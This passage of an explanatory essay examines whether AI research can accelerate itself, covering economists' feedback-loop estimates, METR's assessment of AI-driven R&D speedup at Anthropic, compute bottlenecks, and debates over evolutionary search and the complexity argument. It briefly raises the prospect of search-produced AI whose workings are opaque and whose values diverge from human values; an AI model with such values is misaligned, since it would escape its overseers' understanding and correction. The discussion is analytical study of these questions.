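AI companies now use language-model agents to write code, run experiments and fix errors. The evidence on whether this speeds up AI research covers such agents in general, so it can't show how much evolutionary search contributes.

In September 2026, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists estimated the strength of the loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. With their numbers, one improvement has these effects:

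1. Researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient.
2. The next model scores about 0.065 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.
3. The better model helps with research, which raises total research effort by some percentage.
4. Each 1% of extra effort eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient.

The loop sustains itself if the third step adds more than 1% to research effort, equivalent to about 15% for each whole point on the index.

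The economists have almost no direct evidence on the third step. For a rough estimate, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with the company's AI. Spread over the 16 points that its models had gained since February 2025, this comes to

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement leads to another of about 0.6%, and the whole series adds up to about 2.4%. The loop more than doubles each gain but still fades out.

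Other plausible numbers change the answer. The fourth step assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, but the economists also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% gain would be enough. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high. If AI doubled productivity instead, the gain would be about 4% per point, below either threshold.

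The economists also expect the return to rise as models improve. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop can also stall if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training has two parts that each take half of the computation, and agents improve only one. Training can never become more than twice as efficient, however good the agents get. The economists expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with architectures, where checking a result is expensive.

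The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, gives an idea of what further gains cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average of 4.4% each. METR estimates that a 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, though it calls this figure very uncertain. By the break-even rule, a gain at that price pays off only when applied to training that costs more than $250,000. METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 to spend on improving a version that people had already highly optimised, and the models made only small contributions.

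In a September 2026 post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The economists' main figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* gives both sides of the argument. Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating, and argued that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that every unit of progress has taken more resources than the one before. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very quickly by working persistently through many easy gains, and he expects the same in AI research.

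### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's reports suggest that its models are taking over research tasks faster than they are speeding up overall progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company announced in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

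Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work is risky.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, but Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

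METR then examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. In November it reported that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. This is evidence against Naam's claim that progress had not accelerated, although METR's estimate includes unreleased models that he couldn't have known about.

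The estimate has serious weaknesses. METR warns that the scores come from tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR puts the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning.

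In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect on their own work, about 12 times their usual productivity with the company's best internal model. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up by less. If half of a job becomes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an example from Anthropic, where human code review became the slowest step after Claude began writing more of the code.

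A loop that eventually fades out can still double the rate of progress for a while, so a doubling doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Researchers would need to see progress keep accelerating while staff and computing power stayed fixed, but AI companies have been adding both rapidly.

### Whether experiments limit the loop

Even with far more AI agents, companies would still need computing power to test their ideas. The economists cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

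Suppose agents increase the amount of research labour a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computation to test and the processors are already fully occupied, research doesn't speed up at all. But labour may be able to replace some of the computing. If *L* is labour, *E* is computing for experiments and progress follows

$$R = \sqrt{L \times E}$$

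then research becomes ten times as fast.

Architecture search supports the view that experiments limit progress. Testing designs takes most of the computation, so better proposals help only if they reduce the number or size of the tests, and small tests can favour the wrong design. The economists add that if new algorithms work best at large scale, as many past ones did, companies may need more training compute to benefit from them.

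Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports a similar argument from some critics, that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than the capabilities of its models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but more computing for experiments may still have contributed.

The history of architecture search also supports the other side, since weight sharing showed that a good idea can replace a great deal of computing. Agents might find similar ways to reduce computing, or catch errors before experiments run and stop weak ones early. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

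In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the nine economists, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power by using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. The economists suggest that AI companies could find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

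## Whether search without understanding answers the complexity argument

In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves accept that a singularity "might one day occur" but expect it to take a very long time. They argue that it could happen anywhere near Kurzweil's date only if brain science accelerated massively, and they see no sign of that.

The complexity brake is therefore a claim about speed. A full reply has to show that search can produce results soon enough for slow science not to matter. The reply has three premises and a conclusion:

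1. Selecting for measured performance can improve a system that nobody can explain.
2. Selection can find the kinds of improvement that matter for general intelligence.
3. The cost of searching does not rise faster than the gains.
4. Therefore, limits on understanding need not limit progress.

The experiments support the first premise well. The second rests mostly on an argument from biology, and the third is the most doubtful.

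### Improving a system nobody can explain

When AutoML-Zero used all ten classes of picture, most runs evolved a learning rate calculated from the network's own weights, and the researchers couldn't say why. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes a stranger case, in which Clune and his colleagues trained one network to invent training examples for another. They used gradient descent to adjust the first network according to how well the second then recognised real handwritten digits. The invented examples look nothing like digits, but the second network learned from them four times as fast as from real ones.

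Selection improves on random search far more when good designs are rare than when they are common. Most designs in the DARTS space were already good, so selection added only a few tenths of a point to the accuracy of random designs. On AutoML-Zero's hardest regression test, where good designs were rare, evolution's success rate was 23,000 times that of random search.

A more serious problem is that selection improves only what the test measures. People had to read the code AutoML-Zero evolved to find settings that worked only on the small search tasks. A better test can prevent some faults without anyone reading the code. For example, using 100 regression tasks instead of one stopped programs from relying on stored weights, but someone first had to realise that one task was too few.

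### Where people's understanding came in

People's knowledge entered the searches through the search space, the test, the source of the changes and the reading of the results:

| Search | Search space | Test | Source of changes | Reading of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aging evolution (AmoebaNet-A) | Cells built from eight ready-made operations, in a fixed layout | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 after short training by gradient descent | Random swaps of an operation or a connection | People enlarged the winner and tested its patterns by hand |
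| DARTS | Cells with seven ready-made operations | Loss of a mixed network on held-out pictures | Gradient of that loss | People chose among four cells, and others worked out why some searches failed |
| AutoML-Zero | 65 mathematical operations, three functions and a fixed training loop | Accuracy on many small tasks | Random edits to the code | People removed useless lines, replaced badly chosen constants and identified the techniques |
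| Lion | Programs built from 45 functions, starting from AdamW | Results of training small networks, then larger ones | Random edits to the code | People deleted steps and rounded the constants |
| AlphaEvolve | Almost any program, starting from code people wrote | A scoring program for each problem | A language model, sometimes with ideas from its developers | Google compared the results with code it already used |

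People wrote the test in every case, but the other columns vary a lot. The AmoebaNet-A search could rely on random changes because its space contained many good designs. AutoML-Zero's space had less human knowledge built into it, and the search had to test trillions of programs. AlphaEvolve has the widest space of the five, but its changes come from a model trained on human code and text. When people leave knowledge out of the search space, they seem to need more computation or a better-informed source of changes.

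This doesn't mean that Allen and Greaves were right, because they thought AI would need a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. Designing the NASNet search space mainly took knowledge of which operations had worked in earlier image networks. That knowledge is real but much shallower than a theory of the mind. Allen and Greaves could still argue that shallow knowledge is enough for image classifiers and optimizers but not for general intelligence.

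### Evolution as evidence that search can produce intelligence

Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. He doubts that anyone will do this by writing the whole program directly, but thinks machine learning or artificial evolution could work. According to *The New Atlantis*, he said in a talk that simulated evolution was the most plausible way.

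This argument gives the reply little support, because Allen and Greaves could accept it. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. His argument also relies on people using their intelligence to go faster than evolution, so it isn't purely an argument for search without understanding.

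He acknowledges that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck to produce intelligence. Intelligence did evolve on Earth, but this does little to rule out such luck, because any intelligent observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was.

Chalmers also explains why the way people first build AI matters. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Copying a brain is not extendible beyond a certain point, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Cannon's reply to Allen relies on scanning a brain, so it has the same limit. A scan might produce a working mind, but improving that mind would take either understanding or search.

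Chalmers expects artificial evolution to be extendible, because people could improve the procedure and run it for longer. Architecture search shows that running a search for longer isn't always enough. In NAS-Bench-101, even a perfect search could improve on the accuracy of a ResNet-like cell by only 1.2 percentage points. Someone would have to design a new search space to do better.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

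Clune proposes to automate the search space as far as possible. His AI-generating algorithm would produce architectures, learning algorithms and the environments systems learn in. Architecture search is an early version of the first of these, and projects like AutoML-Zero are early versions of the second.

He argues partly from natural evolution, which he says makes this "the only approach that we are certain can work", and partly from the history of AI. People used to design image features such as edge detectors by hand, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. He expects automated search to replace the hand design of architectures in the same way, and cites the accuracy records of image networks found by search as early evidence.

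So far, searches have produced versions of only some parts of an AI system, including activation functions, optimizers and learning-rate schedules. The attention and convolution that searches used came either from people, who supplied them as ready-made parts or in a starting design, or from a language model that had learned about them in training. Widely used language models such as Llama and Qwen still have a layout that people designed.

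Clune thinks his approach is more likely than hand design to reach general AI first, but he is very uncertain. He notes that natural evolution used an enormous amount of computation. Hand design needs less, and he expects it to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term.

### The missing score for general intelligence

A search for general intelligence would need a way to tell which candidates are closer to it. Clune repeats an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine trying to evolve intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria. Every bacterium would score zero, so the scores could not guide the search until something with the intelligence of a child existed.

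A score can also lead a search away from the best solution. The microwave oven came from radar technology, and engineers rewarded for heating food faster would have had no reason to work on radar. AutoML-Zero avoided this problem because crude versions of gradient descent already raised the score, so evolution could reach a better version in small steps. Nobody has identified a similar series of steps that leads to general intelligence.

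Clune's preferred answer is to stop aiming at one final score and keep generating new challenges. His team's program POET begins with an easy obstacle course and a network that controls a simulated robot:

1. The program trains the network until the robot crosses the course well enough.
2. It copies the course and changes it slightly, for example by widening a gap.
3. It tests the existing networks on the new course and discards the course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any.
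4. It copies the best of these networks to the new course and continues training there, while training on the old course also continues.

Networks can also move between existing courses. In many cases, a network had stopped improving on its course, and a network trained on another course replaced it and did much better.

POET could vary only the hilliness of the ground, the gaps and the obstacles, because people had chosen those settings. A more general version would need a rule for deciding which new environments to keep. Clune suggests favouring those where earlier training helps but there is still something to learn, though he says he doesn't have an answer. People would also have to choose what the networks are made of and how the populations interact. He expects this approach to take fewer human inventions than designing an intelligent system by hand, but that is a hypothesis.

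### Byrnes's case for designing learning algorithms by hand

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) expects people to design the learning algorithm behind general AI. He describes architecture search as adjusting a handful of readable settings in an algorithm that people wrote, whereas evolution produced the brain from scratch.

He argues that automated design works best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated for people to write. One example is an image classifier, which can process thousands of pictures a second and has to capture details such as the shapes and colours of trucks. Learning algorithms meet neither condition, because they can run for weeks and work by simple principles such as gradient descent.

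Slow tests give a search very little information. Byrnes expects an early brain-like learner to need at least weeks or months to build up its knowledge from nothing. At one test a month, ten years would allow 120 tests. AutoML-Zero's evolution needed about 43 million tests to find one acceptable program for affine regression, a much simpler problem. Running tests in parallel would save time but not computation. Byrnes thinks programmers would instead study each result, work out what went wrong and try to fix it, which would make the process depend on understanding again.

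Later results weaken one of his arguments. In 2021 he wrote that people, not automated searches, had invented every well-known learning algorithm. Since then, automated methods have produced Lion and DiscoRL. But the Lion search used small networks that trained in minutes, and DiscoRL learned from games, so neither result shows that a search could handle learners that take months to test.

Byrnes also expects searched systems to run slowly. A large neural network can in principle carry out any algorithm, but it has to do so mostly by multiplying matrices, so it will sort a list far more slowly than an ordinary sorting routine. This is a good argument against searching for algorithms held in a network's weights, but a weaker one against AlphaEvolve, which writes ordinary code and can call the sorting routine.

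### Whether costs rise faster than gains

The third premise depends on how quickly improvement gets harder. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain is only about 21%.

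He doubts that returns will shrink like this. He argues that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing worked when computing was new and many basic discoveries had yet to be made.

Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, considers what happens if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, since the square root of 2 is 1.41. The next gain would be the square root of 1.41, or 19%, and the next 9%. Multiplied together, the gains approach

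$$2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/4} \times 2^{1/8} \times \dots = 2$$

so the AI's line of successors would never exceed twice its own intelligence. The square is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true relationship.

### A brake from the cost of testing

Searches have a cost that people can measure more directly, the cost of finding out whether a change helped. Suppose the accuracy of a design varies between trainings with a standard deviation σ, and a change improves it by *g*. For the gain to be twice its standard error, researchers have to train both the old and new designs

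$$n = 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{g}\right)^2$$

times each. With a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, roughly what Yang and colleagues' repeat trainings imply, the numbers are:

| Gain (percentage points) | Trainings of each design |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 32 |
| 0.025 | 128 |

Each time the gain from a change halves, researchers need four times as many training runs to confirm it, so each unit of gain takes eight times as many runs. If the changes have to work in the largest models, each run also takes more compute as those models grow. Small tests take less compute but can rank designs in the wrong order.

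The growing amount of computing needed for testing resembles the complexity brake in that each step is harder than the last. But companies can buy more tests and run them at the same time, while they can't reliably buy a scientific insight. Search therefore suits a period when computing power is growing quickly. Clune relies on this when he cites Richard Sutton's view that simple methods that can use massive amounts of computing tend to win in the long run. Search also slows down, however, if the computing needed for testing grows faster than the computing available.

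### The savings that researchers devised

Testing can also come to need less computation, as when weight sharing and related methods cut the computation needed for architecture search by a factor of a thousand or more. This supports the third premise but is a problem for the reply as a whole, because the reduction came from researchers who understood why the earlier searches were slow.

One answer is that a wider search could have found these ideas. The 2017 evolution experiments already passed weights from parent to child, and a search that could change its own procedure might have progressed in steps from there to sharing weights among all candidates.

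That search would have been extremely expensive at the time. Its candidates would be search methods, so each test would be a complete architecture search. At the cost of one AmoebaNet-A run, testing 20,000 of them would take

$$20{,}000 \times 3{,}150 = 63 \text{ million GPU-days}$$

If each search used as much compute as one ENAS search, which already uses weight sharing, the total would be about 9,000. Searching for better search methods became practical largely because people had already found a good method. Smaller tasks would have reduced the first figure, but the gains might not have carried over to larger tasks.

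Chalmers suggests that ideas like this can also come from hill-leaping, in which a designer sees a promising, quite different kind of design and goes straight to it instead of improving the current one in small steps (hill-climbing). Random mutation can do this only by luck. People can do it, and perhaps so can language models such as the one that rewrote EvoX's search rules. But if a current model proposed weight sharing, it might only be recalling a published paper.

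This history counts against the idea that blind selection is enough. It doesn't show that AI needs a deep science of cognition, because the researchers who devised weight sharing had only noticed that earlier searches discarded useful weights.

### Automating the rest of the research

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a way to automate AI research task by task, without needing blind selection or a single machine that redesigns itself. He divides the research into loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, creating benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. Different systems could automate different tasks, and improvements in one task would help with the others. He argues that if people can automate any given set of tasks, they can eventually automate all of AI research.

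This avoids the problem of scoring general intelligence, because a chip and a training algorithm can each have their own test. But the results still have to work together. Clune's objection to hand design, that a part that works well with some components may fail with others, applies equally to parts found by separate automated searches. For example, the language-model improvements that Gundlach and colleagues combined produced a much smaller gain together than expected from their separate results.

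Drexler expects people to move from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating performance. In terms of the earlier table, human knowledge would then enter mainly through the test. People might no longer need to understand how a system works, but progress would depend on how well they can judge the results.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, claims that automating research would not by itself produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Lossy self-improvement* endorses the complexity brake and predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential. It also predicts that AI models will become central to AI development, but with more waste and repetition as companies add computing power and agents.

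*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once and then use for many tasks. One model can write code, suggest architectures and analyse experiments, so Drexler's division of AI into separate specialised systems was not a good guide. His division of research into separate tasks holds up better, because each task can keep its own test whichever model performs it.

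### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if all three premises were true, a lack of understanding could slow progress by making people cautious. Clune expects an AI-generating algorithm to produce a machine whose workings people don't understand. He also thinks its values are less likely to match human values than those of a machine built piece by piece, and that its creators might not realise until afterwards that they had found the key ingredients.

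People might reasonably delay or refuse to use such a machine. Chalmers thinks unwillingness, including deliberate prevention, is the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen. The conclusion is therefore safer as a claim about what search can produce than about what people will build and use.

### Ordinary training as a stronger example

The ordinary training that architecture search relies on may be the clearest example of improvement without understanding, because gradient descent can improve a network without anyone knowing what each weight does. Drexler notes that deep-learning methods are opaque and may remain so. By contrast, people who worked through AutoML-Zero's 26-line image classifier could explain most of it.

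Training also gets far more information from each test. An evolutionary search usually gets one score for each candidate it trains. One backward pass through a network with 70 billion weights gives a slope for every weight. This is why gradient descent can adjust so many weights when random mutation would be far too slow.

Byrnes considers GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, great evidence that a learning algorithm people understand can acquire a common-sense model of the world. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text. Nobody first had to explain how people acquire common sense, so GPT-3 challenges Allen and Greaves more directly than a slightly better image network does.

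Defenders of the complexity argument could object that the understanding came from the training data, since people wrote the text. That is partly right, because the text contains a great deal of human knowledge. But people can write sensibly about the world without knowing how their brains do it, and the text contains no complete theory of cognition.

People did understand the training procedure, and Byrnes thinks this is the part they need to understand. He compares the human genome to the code that trains a network, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. The genome holds less than one gigabyte, or eight billion bits, while the main part of the brain involved in thinking has more than 100 trillion connections. That leaves less than one bit of genome for every 12,500 connections, so learning must supply most of the detail. (The number of connections is only a rough guide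 to how much information the brain stores, as he acknowledges.)

On this view, Allen and Greaves were wrong about where the difficulty lies. A trained mind can be too complicated to explain even though the procedure that trains it is simple enough for people to design. But Byrnes also expects general AI to need learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet, and thinks people will have to work out how those algorithms should operate.
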